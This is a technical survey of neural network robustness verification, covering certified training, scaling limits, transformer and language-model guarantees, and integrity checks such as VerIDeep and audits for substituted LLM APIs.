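Hybrid MILP, introduced in the section on RefineZono, runs α,β-CROWN for 10 seconds per image, or 30 on the two largest networks in the table, before turning to partial MILP. On the MNIST networks, its share of undecided images was 37 to 46 percentage points lower than that of α,β-CROWN with the 2,000-second limit.

The gain on CNN-B, the only convolutional network among the hard ones, was nine points. Hybrid MILP took slightly longer on this network than α,β-CROWN with the long limit, which averaged 373 seconds. CNN-B has about two million parameters, so the evidence for larger convolutional networks comes from one example.

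Partial MILP limits exponential growth by solving many small problems instead of a few large ones. It solves two problems per neuron, each involving at most 2ᴷ linear programs, where K is the number of binary variables. K is at most about 50 on the fully connected networks. On CNN-B, K is 200 for the second layer and can reach 300 for the outputs, so the method depends on the solver skipping nearly all combinations. Hybrid MILP is also incomplete, because it never encodes all the unstable neurons exactly.

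### Skipping cases along a path

Ren and colleagues' tool, BMiner, reduces the number of cases a verifier has to bound. The splits form a tree, and the lower bound on the margin usually rises along each path until it becomes positive. Ordinary branch and bound computes a bound after every split, whereas BMiner splits several neurons at once, in steps of increasing size. When it reaches a case it can prove, it searches backwards for the point where the bound first becomes positive, because a proof after fewer splits covers more of the problem.

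If a path needs 20 splits, the ordinary method computes 21 bounds. Checking after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 splits, then repeatedly halving the interval between 16 and 32, requires about ten bounds. A second version of BMiner predicts the position from how fast the bound is rising.

The search relies on the bound not falling after a split, but the bound sometimes falls because α,β-CROWN tunes its slopes again each time and can end up with a worse result. Ren and colleagues found that the bound never fell on 97% to 99% of the paths for four of their five networks, but on only 72% for the fifth. A fall can waste time but cannot cause a false proof, since BMiner accepts a case only after computing a positive bound for it. On 500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems, BMiner reduced the average verification time by 17% to 30%, and by 44.7% at most.

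### Reusing conflicts between queries

Finding the largest ε at which an image keeps its label takes many similar queries, and verifiers normally solve each one from scratch. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that reuses results from one query in later ones. When the verifier rules out a combination of active and inactive neurons, it records that combination as a conflict.

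Suppose that at ε = 0.1 no counterexample has neuron p active and neuron q inactive. The same is true at ε = 0.05, because the smaller box lies inside the larger one. A conflict like this carries over to a new query whenever the new query's input set and its set of forbidden outputs both lie within the old ones. It does not carry over from a smaller ε to a larger one, because the larger box may contain new counterexamples.

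Before each split, a SAT solver compares the current case with the stored conflicts. If the case contains a known conflict, the verifier discards the case. If neuron p being active conflicts with neuron q being inactive, then q must be active in any case where p is active, so the verifier doesn't need to split on q. NeuralSAT also learns from conflicts, but within a single query.

Elsaleh and colleagues added the method to Marabou and tested it on three tasks: finding the largest safe ε, verifying a property by repeated input splitting, and finding a smallest set of input features that determines the network's answer. It made verification up to 1.9 times as fast. The method could be added to any branch-and-bound verifier, but the speedup is relative to Marabou, which is much slower than α,β-CROWN on some networks. On the MNIST 5×100 network, Liao and colleagues found that Marabou certified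 28% of the images with a limit of 10,000 seconds per image, while α,β-CROWN certified 33% with a limit of 10 seconds.

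## Why deep and large networks remain hard to certify

RefineZono, RefinePoly and most branch-and-bound verifiers start with a fast pass that bounds every neuron, and their slower steps can tighten loose bounds only to a limited extent. On a large network, the fast pass may take too much memory or time, or its errors may grow from layer to layer. The network itself may also be hard to verify, because ordinary training does nothing to make proofs easier.

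### The cost of one pass

DeepZ represents each layer as a table with one row per neuron and one column per noise symbol, so a layer with n neurons and p symbols needs about n × p coefficients. Each input pixel starts with one symbol, and each unstable ReLU adds another.

The largest network that Singh and colleagues tested with DeepZ had about 88,500 hidden units. Suppose one layer of such a network has 20,000 neurons, and 10,000 neurons in the layers before it are unstable. DeepZ uses one symbol for each of the 784 input pixels and one for each unstable neuron, which makes 10,784 symbols. Each neuron in the layer has a coefficient for every symbol, so the layer has about 216 million coefficients. DeepZ stores each coefficient as an interval to allow for rounding. At 16 bytes per interval, the layer takes 3.5 GB of memory, compared with 160 kB when the network runs on one picture. Many coefficients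 in the early layers of a convolutional network are zero, so a program that skips them needs less memory.

Making the network ten times as wide, with the same share of unstable neurons, makes n and p about ten times as large, and the table then takes over 300 GB. Singh and colleagues ran their convolutional networks on a machine with 512 GB of memory.

Time grows even faster than memory. Passing the table through a fully connected layer of N neurons takes N² × p multiplications, and p grows with depth. If a fixed share of the neurons is unstable, the total number of multiplications for L layers grows in proportion to L²N³.

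DeepPoly has the same growth because it substitutes backwards from every layer to the inputs, rather than carrying noise symbols forward. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) describes each backward step as the product of two N × N matrices, which takes about N³ operations. A layer at depth ℓ needs ℓ such steps, so a network with L layers needs about L²N³ operations. Doubling the depth quadruples the work, and doubling the width multiplies it by eight. Interval analysis needs only about LN² operations. The ratio is L × N, the number of neurons, so for a million neurons back-substitution takes roughly a million times as many operations as interval analysis.

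These figures assume dense layers, but the analysis is also slow in practice. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that DeepPoly took about 41 hours on a processor to analyse a single image with an 18-layer residual network. Summarising blocks of layers and stopping each substitution after four steps cut this to 54 minutes.

### How errors spread through the layers

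In one example network, every layer computes (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, plus biases that keep each neuron's central value at 10. Each input may move by up to 1 from its centre. Every second layer restores the original deviations, so no neuron moves more than √2 (about 1.4) from 10, and every ReLU is stable.

Interval analysis multiplies the possible deviation by √2 at every layer, so it reaches 8 after six layers and 11.3 after seven. The computed range is then −1.3 to 21.3, which includes zero, so a verifier using intervals treats the neurons as unstable even though none of them is.

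A zonotope represents this network exactly, since it loses nothing in affine layers. Its errors begin at neurons that really are unstable, and then create false instability further on. In the two-input example from the DeepZ section, x₇ ranges from 1 to 3, but DeepZ's lower bound is 0.5. Suppose a new neuron in the next layer receives x₇ − 0.75:

| | Range of the input | Treatment of the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
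| True values | 0.25 to 2.25 | Stable, no approximation needed |
| DeepZ | −0.25 to 2.25 | Unstable, replaced by a band 0.225 high |

The band adds new error, which carries into the next layer along with the existing error. Each band adds a noise symbol, so imprecision slows the analysis too.

Results from ETH Zurich's SRI Lab are consistent with this growth of error. Of the MNIST images that withstood attacks, RefinePoly certified 61% on the 6×100 network and 52% on the deeper 9×100 network. With 200 neurons per layer, the share fell from 77% on six layers to 68% on nine. The networks withstood the attacks about equally well, so most of the drop probably comes from the verifier.

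### Size is a poor guide to difficulty

α,β-CROWN left half of the images undecided on an MNIST network with 500 ReLU neurons. Liao and colleagues also ran it on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, which has 107,496, and it decided every image in about two seconds. The ResNet was so much easier because its developers had trained it for verification, at a large cost in accuracy.

Neuron count is a better guide to certification difficulty than parameter count, because noise symbols and case splits depend on the neurons. Convolutional layers reuse the same parameters for many neurons. A 3 × 3 filter with a bias has ten parameters, but sliding it over an MNIST image produces 676 neurons. A fully connected layer with as many neurons would need over 530,000 parameters.

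Several other factors matter more:

- **The distance ε.** The ranges of first-layer neurons widen in proportion to ε, so more of them include zero.
- **Depth.** It adds backward steps and gives errors more layers in which to grow.
- **Width.** It raises the cost steeply, but it can help a network that someone trains for certification. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, cite earlier work in which a wider version of the standard seven-layer network did best.
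- **Input dimension.** If every input may move by ε, a neuron connected to all of them may move by ε times the sum of its absolute weights. VGG16's pictures have 49 times as many input values as CIFAR-10's. If weights shrink with the square root of the number of inputs, as they commonly do at the start of training, the sum is still seven times as large.

How a network is trained can matter more than all of these factors. Ordinary training optimizes a network to label the training images correctly. It does not penalize margins that disappear when an image changes slightly, or neurons whose inputs lie close to zero. Many networks therefore have small margins, which require tight bounds to certify, and many unstable neurons, which increase the computation needed for tight bounds.

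Training may also explain why DeepZ was so much slower on ConvSuper than on ConvBig. At ε = 0.1, it took 133 seconds per image on ConvSuper and 5 on ConvBig, although ConvSuper has less than twice as many neurons. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab lists both networks as trained with DiffAI, but Müller, Serre and colleagues list their ConvSuper, which is about the same size, as normally trained. If theirs is the network DeepZ was tested on, its training would account for much of the extra time.

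### Training for certification

Certified training puts a verifier inside the training loop. With two classes, the usual training loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin, so a larger margin gives a smaller loss. The methods differ in which margin they insert. The numbers below are an illustration for one picture:

| Type of training | Margin used | Example margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | At the picture itself | 4 | 0.02 |
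| Adversarial | At the worst nearby picture an attack finds | 1 | 0.31 |
| Certified | A verifier's lower bound for all nearby pictures | −2 | 2.13 |

The true worst-case margin lies between −2 and 1. Adversarial training lowers a loss that may be too optimistic, because the attack can miss a worse image. Certified training avoids this by computing the loss from the verifier's bound. That bound is a formula in the network's parameters, so the training program can calculate how to change each parameter to raise the bound.

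DiffAI, from 2018, does this with abstract interpretation. Interval bound propagation (IBP), from the same year, uses plain intervals. Zico Kolter and Eric Wong developed a method based on a dual problem, and *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* proves that this method computes the same neuron ranges as DeepZ. Researchers usually increase ε gradually during training because starting at its full value makes training unstable.

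A network trained this way has relatively few unstable neurons, so even a crude verifier loses little precision on it.

Training with interval bounds usually works better than training with linear relaxations, even though linear relaxations are tighter and work better in the verifier. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites an explanation from earlier work that the tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise.

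Training on pure interval bounds restricts the network heavily and lowers its accuracy. Newer methods mix in adversarial training:

- SABR computes interval bounds on a small box around an adversarial picture instead of the whole permitted region.
- MTL-IBP minimises (1 − α) × adversarial loss + α × interval loss. For the picture in the table, α = 0.1 would give 0.49.
- CC-Dist and AD-CERT also learn from a "teacher", a network with the same architecture that has had adversarial training. CC-Dist imitates the teacher's internal values, and AD-CERT imitates its output probabilities.

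The mixed losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss. This doesn't weaken the certificates, because a sound verifier checks the trained network separately.

Melis and colleagues varied α, the weight of the interval loss in AD-CERT, between 0.0005 and 0.05. Lowering α improved ordinary accuracy and resistance to attacks. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but fell sharply once α was too small.

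### What certification costs in accuracy

The next table gives recent results. Standard accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that the network labels correctly. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, and ImageNet64 is the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset with its images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The ImageNet64 figures come from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026).

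| Pictures | ε | Training method | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | IBP, retuned | 69.2% | 56.0% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | SABR, retuned | 82.0% | 64.1% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | IBP, retuned | 51.0% | 35.4% | Kaulen and colleagues |
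| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 35.8% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% | Melis and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.1% | 28.2% | Melis and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.8% | 30.7% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| ImageNet64 | 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.6% | 14.1% | De Palma |

At ε = 8/255, eight years of work on interval training have added little to certified accuracy. When Kaulen and colleagues gave older methods the same automated tuning as newer ones, plain IBP came within half a percentage point of AD-CERT's certified accuracy. SortNet does better with a different architecture, in which no score can change by more than the largest change to any single input value. A margin above 2ε between the top two scores therefore proves robustness without bounding each neuron.

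The retuned figures are probably too high because Kaulen and colleagues chose the training settings on the test images. They say this is common in the field, and they did it to make their results comparable with earlier ones. When they chose the settings on separate images, every method they tested on CIFAR-10 did worse.

Training the AD-CERT networks to be certifiable made them less accurate than their teachers. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher classified 88.7% of images correctly and withstood a strong set of attacks on 72.4%. AD-CERT's network scored 79.2% and 68.4% on the same two measures. At 8/255, AD-CERT's standard accuracy was 53.7%, almost 20 points below the teacher's 73.6%. The teachers were adversarially trained, which usually lowers accuracy too, so the gap to an ordinary network is larger.

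In return, verifiers can prove properties of the certified network that they mostly cannot prove of the teacher. Melis and colleagues estimated the teachers' certified accuracy at about zero because α,β-CROWN verified none of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds each, but ten pictures are too few to establish this. De Palma checked 500 pictures for each of his own teachers and certified 1.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, none at 8/255, and 17.4% on TinyImageNet, where his certified network reached 32.6% on the same pictures.

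Verification remains slow even after this training. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to check their MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and did not change the ranking of the networks.

### GPUPoly: residual networks with up to a million neurons

GPUPoly, the verifier by Müller, Serre and colleagues, computes DeepPoly's bounds on a graphics card and avoids much of the L²N³ computation.

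Skipping zeros is one way to reduce the computation. A neuron in a convolutional layer depends only on a window of the previous layer, and this window grows as the substitution moves backwards. With 3 × 3 filters that move one pixel at a time, the window is 11 pixels wide after five layers and covers 12% of a 32 × 32 image. GPUPoly calculates the window's position in advance and multiplies only the matrix entries inside it, since the rest are zero. The saving shrinks with depth, because the window can cover the whole image after 16 such layers.

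The other approach is to stop early. GPUPoly first runs a quick interval analysis. If this shows that a neuron is stable, its ReLU needs no approximation, so a tighter range for it would not improve the result. GPUPoly substitutes backwards only for the remaining neurons, and stops refining each one's bounds once they exclude zero.

The results on CIFAR-10 residual networks depend heavily on training. PGD, projected gradient descent, is the attack used for the adversarial training in this table:

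| Network | Neurons | Training | ε | Correct, of 1,000 | Certified | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | PGD | 1/500 | 823 | 648 | 397 s |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 372 | 268 | 0.017 s |
| ResNet34 | 967,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 356 | 229 | 0.035 s |

The claim that GPUPoly verifies a million neurons in 34.5 milliseconds is based on the 34-layer network, whose certified accuracy is 23%. That time is a median, and the analysis takes far longer on the few images for which early stopping fails.

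Verifying a PGD-trained ResNet18 took over 20,000 times as long as verifying a DiffAI-trained one, even though the allowed perturbation was one sixteenth as large. Serre, Müller and colleagues acknowledge in their poster *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* that GPUPoly is no faster than DeepPoly on PGD-trained networks. This is probably because interval analysis proves too few of these networks' neurons stable.

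The 648 certificates for the PGD network are also weaker than they look. Images are usually stored with 256 brightness levels, and on a scale from 0 to 1, ε = 1/500 is about half the step between adjacent levels. The certified box around a stored image therefore contains no other image stored that way.

GPUPoly is still an advance on cruder methods. CROWN-IBP, which uses interval bounds for the hidden layers, could not certify any images on the PGD-trained networks. But GPUPoly's most impressive speeds apply to networks that have already lost much of their accuracy.

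### Why transformers are harder

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, include operations that an ordinary ReLU network lacks. Every weighted sum in a ReLU network uses fixed weights, but a transformer's attention layers also multiply a "query" computed from one word by a "key" computed from another, so both factors vary with the input.

Suppose a query is 1 + 0.5η₁ and a key is 1 − 0.5η₁. Their product is 1 − 0.25η₁², which lies between 0.75 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives 0.25 to 2.25 because it ignores the shared symbol. A zonotope cannot store the square, but it can replace η₁² with 0.5 + 0.5η₂, where η₂ is a new symbol, which in this case gives the exact range. With thousands of symbols, there are millions of such products. A verifier has to combine most of them into a few new symbols, which discards the information about how they depend on the inputs.

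Attention then applies softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If two scores can differ by up to 2 in either direction, each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. If both weights multiply the value 5, the weighted average is always 5, but interval arithmetic gives a range of 1.2 to 8.8 because it bounds each weight separately, without using the fact that they add up to 1.

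*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) handles softmax by breaking it into functions of one variable. For three scores, let d₁ and d₂ be the amounts by which the two rivals exceed the first score. The first weight is then σ(−s), where σ is the sigmoid and

s = d₁ + ln(1 + e^(d₂ − d₁)).

The method bounds each function separately and keeps the shared symbols, so it can bound the difference between two weights directly. The paper's claim that no earlier method handled softmax soundly for whole sets of inputs seems too strong, since DeepT, the zonotope verifier for transformers by Bonaert and colleagues, dates from 2021. Newer work such as *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) aims for tighter bounds.

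Many transformers also replace ReLU with a smooth function called GELU, which has no stable case, so every neuron with an uncertain input adds a noise symbol. The smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has 12 layers, each with 3,072 such neurons per token (a word or piece of a word). A text of 100 tokens would create about 3.7 million symbols. The last layer holds 76,800 values, so storing them the way DeepZ does would take about 4.5 TB, without counting the symbols from attention. Practical methods have to merge symbols as they go, which makes their bounds less precise.

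Text also makes it harder to define the input set. A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers, and a verifier can draw an ε-box around that list, but almost none of the points in the box correspond to a word. Replacing words with synonyms is closer to how people reword text, but ten words with five alternatives each give almost ten million sentences, and a shape that encloses them all also contains many points that are not sentences. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026) concludes that there is still no adequate mathematical model of tokens and changes in meaning.

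### Guarantees for language models

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes certificates for pretrained transformers on the scale of BERT-tiny, with about 4 million parameters, and GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million. It uses polynomial zonotopes, which can store products of noise symbols, so the products of queries and keys are exact in BERT-tiny. GPT-2 needs an extra error term because it normalises the values first.

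Researchers who study a network's inner workings often describe what one attention head does on one sentence, such as which word it weights most. These certificates extend such a finding to a bounded set of inputs, for example one built from five paraphrases, but they do not establish that the model's answers are correct or safe. The choice of input set also matters, since the method could not distinguish two heads of BERT-tiny with a box of ε = 0.002 but could with a set built from paraphrases.

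*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) provides a different guarantee, for a single fixed prompt. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and hence to every possible response. BEAVER explores these responses as a tree and uses a separate checker to decide whether each one has a required property. Suppose the acceptable responses found so far have a total probability of 0.62 and the unacceptable ones 0.05. The remaining 0.33 has not been resolved, so the probability of an acceptable response must be between 0.62 and 0.95. Further exploration narrows this range.

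Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on three safety tasks with five popular large language models. It proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling-based verifier did, with fewer runs of the model. BEAVER can handle such models because it runs them normally, without enclosing a set of inputs in a shape. For the same reason, its bounds for a prompt don't apply if one word changes. Wadhwa and colleagues extend the bounds to distributions of prompts, but that guarantee is statistical.

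As of 2025–2026, GPT-2 appears to be about the largest model with deterministic guarantees over a set of inputs, and only for properties of its attention. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,400 times as many as the smallest GPT-2. The largest open-weight models of 2025 have around a trillion.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* predicts that progress in abstract interpretation will make it possible to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters. Results on image classifiers give limited support for this. The fastest proofs relied on networks trained for certification, and this training reduced accuracy by a large amount that developers of language models would be unlikely to accept.

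## VerIDeep and checks on the parameters themselves

The proofs in the previous sections assume that the verifier has the exact parameters of the network in use. VerIDeep, introduced in the first section, tests whether a cloud service still uses the parameters the owner uploaded. Rounding and hardware faults can also shift the weights slightly. To account for such errors, a proof must cover every set of weights within a stated tolerance.

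### How VerIDeep chooses its queries

VerIDeep requires the owner to keep a trusted copy of the network. It works as follows:

1. The owner chooses which weights W to watch.
2. Starting from a natural image, a program adjusts the pixels in small steps to increase the sensitivity S(x) = Σᵢ ‖∂fᵢ/∂W‖², where fᵢ is the i-th output. It keeps every pixel in the valid range and the image close to the original.
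3. The program repeats this for many images and selects a few that together activate as many neurons as possible.
4. The owner runs these sensitive samples through the trusted copy and stores the outputs.
5. Later, the owner sends the same images to the service. Any difference in the outputs suggests that the parameters have changed.

If someone changes the weights by a small amount ΔW, output i changes by about (∂fᵢ/∂W) · ΔW. The owner does not know ΔW in advance, so VerIDeep makes the derivatives as large as possible. If every direction of ΔW is equally likely, S is proportional to the average squared change in the outputs.

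Step 3 is greedy. The program repeatedly adds the image that activates the most neurons not yet covered. If three candidates would activate 4, 8 and 3 such neurons, it adds the second.

The test images must look natural. Otherwise, a dishonest company could recognise them, run the intact network on them, and use the altered one for everyone else.

### An example with two weights

Consider a network with one input x and two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(1 − x). Its output is f = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂, with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The derivatives of f with respect to the two weights are h₁ and h₂, so S = h₁² + h₂².

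Suppose x = 2 is a natural input and the program may move it by at most 1. The sensitivity is 4 at x = 2 and reaches its maximum of 9 at x = 3, so the program chooses x = 3. Raising w₁ by 0.1 changes the output by 0.3 there, compared with 0.2 at x = 2.

But h₂ is zero at x = 3, so no change to w₂, however large, affects the output. The owner needs another sample that activates h₂. Starting from x = −1, the program moves to x = −2, where h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 3.

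| Weights in use | Output at x = 3 | Output at x = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1 (original) | 6 | 3 |
| w₁ = 2.1, w₂ = 1 | 6.3 | 3 |
| w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1.5 | 6 | 4.5 |

Samples that activate every neuron can still miss a change to the weights. At x = 0.5 both neurons have the value 0.5, so raising w₁ by 0.4 and lowering w₂ by 0.4 leaves the output at 1.5. With thousands of watched weights, many combinations of changes cancel out on any small set of samples. If the service returns only a label, a change in the scores is visible only when it changes the top class.

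### The 2019 results

He, Zhang and Lee, in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), tested the method on image classifiers with 7 to 16 layers. They altered the networks by adding a hidden trigger, by two kinds of retraining on false data, and by compression. They watched only the weights of the last layer, because all the attacks known to them changed that layer. Generating one sample took about three seconds.

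The table shows how often the test missed the change when the service returned only its top label:

| Type of change | 1 query | 2 queries | 3 queries | 8 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger | 5.93% | 0.22% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Retraining, any wrong label | 12.26% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Retraining, one chosen wrong label | 2.20% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Compression | 48.93% | 15.56% | 4.72% | 0.04% |

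Eight queries therefore detected every type of change more than 99.95% of the time. Compression was the hardest to detect, since the compressed network had been retrained to keep its accuracy. However, the paper's figures for compression are inconsistent. Eight samples gave a missing rate of 0.04% here, but another table lists 18 as necessary for a rate of 0.1%.

Ordinary test images also reveal changes, but less efficiently. To miss a hidden trigger at most once in 10,000 tests, an owner needs 38 ordinary images or three sensitive samples. Detection also improves when the service gives more detailed answers. With a single query, the missing rate for the hidden trigger fell from 5.93% to 0.43% when the service also reported the top label's probability to two decimal places.

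He and colleagues tested whether an attacker could evade the check by generating sensitive samples from the intact network and training the altered one to answer them correctly. This made detection easier. For one type of retraining, the missing rate with one query fell from 12.26% to 4.82%, probably because the extra training moved the weights further from the original. The attacker's samples differed from the owner's, so the experiment does not cover an attacker who has obtained the owner's samples.

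### Why matching answers are not a proof

The detection rates were measured on the altered networks in these experiments. The probability that a given service is intact also depends on how likely tampering is and what form it takes.

No test of this kind can prove that the parameters are unchanged. Eight queries to a ten-class network can return at most 10⁸ combinations of top labels, but two 32-bit weights alone have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible settings, so many different networks must give the same eight answers.

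Even identical outputs on all inputs would not prove that two networks have identical parameters. For example, doubling all the weights and the bias that feed into a ReLU neuron, and halving its outgoing weights, leaves the network's function the same, so the change is harmless to users.

VerIDeep also assumes that every query reaches the same network. If a company sends a random tenth of its traffic to an altered network, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that ten queries all miss it, however sensitive the samples are.

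The stored answers come from the owner's copy, so they reflect any fault present before the upload. If a supplier had planted a hidden trigger in the network before the owner received it, the network would pass the sample check with the trigger intact.

### False alarms and the solver-based version

He and colleagues state that false positives are impossible because a network always gives the same output for the same input. Docena, Wahl and colleagues dispute this in *Sensitive Samples Revisited* (2021). Rounding can differ between processors and compilers, so an intact network may give slightly different outputs in the cloud. A sample whose label flips after a tiny weight change is also likely to have a small margin, which makes it more vulnerable to rounding differences.

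Docena and colleagues therefore report tampering only if the output probability changes by at least one percentage point. They also use an SMT solver instead of VerIDeep's search, which moves in small steps. The solver receives the network, a description of the expected tampering and the required change in output, and searches for an image that meets all the conditions. Unlike VerIDeep's search, it does not need a good starting point or a convex set of allowed images.

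Finding one image that exposes every possible change to the weights is too hard for the solver, so VerIDeep models a typical attack on the last layer and then tests the resulting image on an altered network. In the first experiment, the solver took about a minute to find an image for a traffic-sign classifier with layers of 30, 20, 10 and 1 neurons. The altered network's probability differed from the original's by 7.4 percentage points, while storing the original weights at a lower precision changed it by less than 0.001 points, so the threshold clearly separated the two cases.

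The number of ReLU cases limits this method, as it does other exact ones. To speed it up, Docena and colleagues first fix every ReLU in the state it most often has on the training data, then release the least consistent ReLUs one at a time. With this improvement, the solver handled a network with layers of 60, 40, 20 and 1 neurons, but it ran out of resources on one with layers of 90, 60, 30 and 1. VerIDeep's search works on VGG16, a far larger network.

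### Hashes and cryptographic proofs

A hash is better evidence than any set of queries if the owner can compute it on the file in use. But the owner cannot rely on the company to supply that file, because a dishonest company could send the original while running a different one. The VerIDeep paper does not address whether the company executes the network correctly, and suggests protected hardware, such as Intel's SGX enclaves, for that.

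VeriDL has a similar name but addresses an earlier stage, when a client pays a company to train the network. The company might stop early to save money. Dong, Zhang and Wang (2021), in *VeriDL*, describe a cryptographic proof that training has converged, meaning that further training would barely reduce the error:

1. The client signs the training data and sends it to the company.
2. The company trains the network and reports its error E₁. It then runs one more round of training and reports the new error E₂.
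3. It adds a proof that contains disguised versions of the data and some intermediate results.
4. A third party uses the proof to check that both errors come from the signed data, and accepts the network if |E₁ − E₂| is below a set limit.

The third party never sees the data. The proof relies on a bilinear pairing, a function e for which e(gᵃ, gᵇ) = e(g, g)ᵃᵇ. Given only gᵃ, gᵇ and gᶜ, anyone can check whether c = ab by comparing e(gᵃ, gᵇ) with e(g, gᶜ). Training consists largely of sums and products, so these checks can cover the steps that involve the hidden data.

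Dong and colleagues call VeriDL's guarantee deterministic and VerIDeep's only probabilistic, but the two tools check different things. VeriDL establishes that the network's error had stopped changing on the client's data. It does not show that the network is accurate on new data or that a cloud service later runs it. The experiments used fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons, and the proofs were smaller than 25 MB.

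A service could also provide a cryptographic proof with an individual answer to show that it ran the agreed network on the given input. Dong and colleagues mention two examples: SafetyNets, which requires polynomial activation functions and so excludes ReLU, and ZEN, which allows only ReLU.

| Check | What the checker needs | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file actually in use | The file is unchanged |
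| VerIDeep | A trusted copy and a few queries | The answers to those queries are unchanged |
| Solver-based samples | A trusted copy of a small network and a model of the expected attack | The answers changed by less than the threshold |
| VeriDL | Signed training data and the company's proof | Training had converged on that data |

### Which language model is answering?

Many companies resell access to other companies' large language models. *KBF* (2026) points out that a reseller can profit by advertising an expensive model and secretly serving a cheap one.

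VerIDeep is hard to apply to closed language models. Customers have no copy of the weights, so they cannot compute the derivatives it needs. Language models also usually sample their words at random, so an honest provider can return different answers to the same prompt. Auditors therefore compare distributions of answers.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. In such a test, the auditor scores this answer and several from a trusted copy of the model, then ranks them. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Over many prompts, a surplus of high or low ranks is evidence of a different model. The researchers tested the method on quantised models, which store their weights with fewer bits, and on retrained models and complete replacements.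 The method uses ordinary prompts, which makes an audit harder for the service to recognise.

*KBF* identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge and compares a reseller with the official service, so the auditor needs no copy of the weights. On 16 commercial services from eight model families, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense. It raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself, but with so few comparisons, a test with a 17% false-alarm rate would also raise none about one time in twenty.

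Honest services also differ in their settings and hardware. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for this by adjusting the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, then counting the answers that remain very unlikely. It met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 honest services tested. With a few hundred requests, which cost cents in total, it could detect a service that replaced only 10% of its answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also looks for partial substitution, using only the returned text. It first runs a small trial to estimate how many queries the audit needs.

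### Proofs that cover a range of weights

Robustness to errors in the weights requires f_θ(x) to be in Y for every input x in X and every parameter vector θ in a given set Θ. For quantisation, Θ can be a box, since rounding to multiples of 0.1, for example, moves each weight by at most 0.05. Θ is useful when nobody knows the exact errors in advance. If the rounded weights are already known, they define a fixed network that an ordinary verifier can check.

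Interval arithmetic extends easily to this problem. In the small network from the first section, z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂), with z₁ between 1 and 3 and z₂ between 0 and 2. Suppose the weight on z₂ can be any number w from 2.7 to 3.3. The smallest possible product wz₂ is still 0, so z₃ is still at least 1 and the margin, 3z₃ + z₄, is at least 3. This proves that every input in the box keeps its label for all these weights.

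A larger error can break the property. If a fault reverses the sign of the weight, so that w = −3, the input (1.4, 0.6) gives z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0.8. Both z₃ and z₄ are zero, so the two classes tie and the margin is no longer positive.

With zonotopes, the weight gets its own noise symbol, so w = 3 + 0.3η_w. The neuron's form is ẑ₂ = 1 + 0.5η₁ − 0.5η₂, and the product is

wz₂ = 3 + 1.5η₁ − 1.5η₂ + 0.3η_w + 0.15η_w(η₁ − η₂).

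A zonotope cannot store the last term, which lies between −0.3 and 0.3, so the verifier replaces it with 0.3η_new. This makes the bounds on z₁ + wz₂ looser:

| Method | Weight fixed at 3 | Weight between 2.7 and 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [1, 9] | [1, 9.6] |
| Zonotopes | [2, 8] | [1.4, 8.6] |
| True range | [2, 8] | [2, 8.6] |

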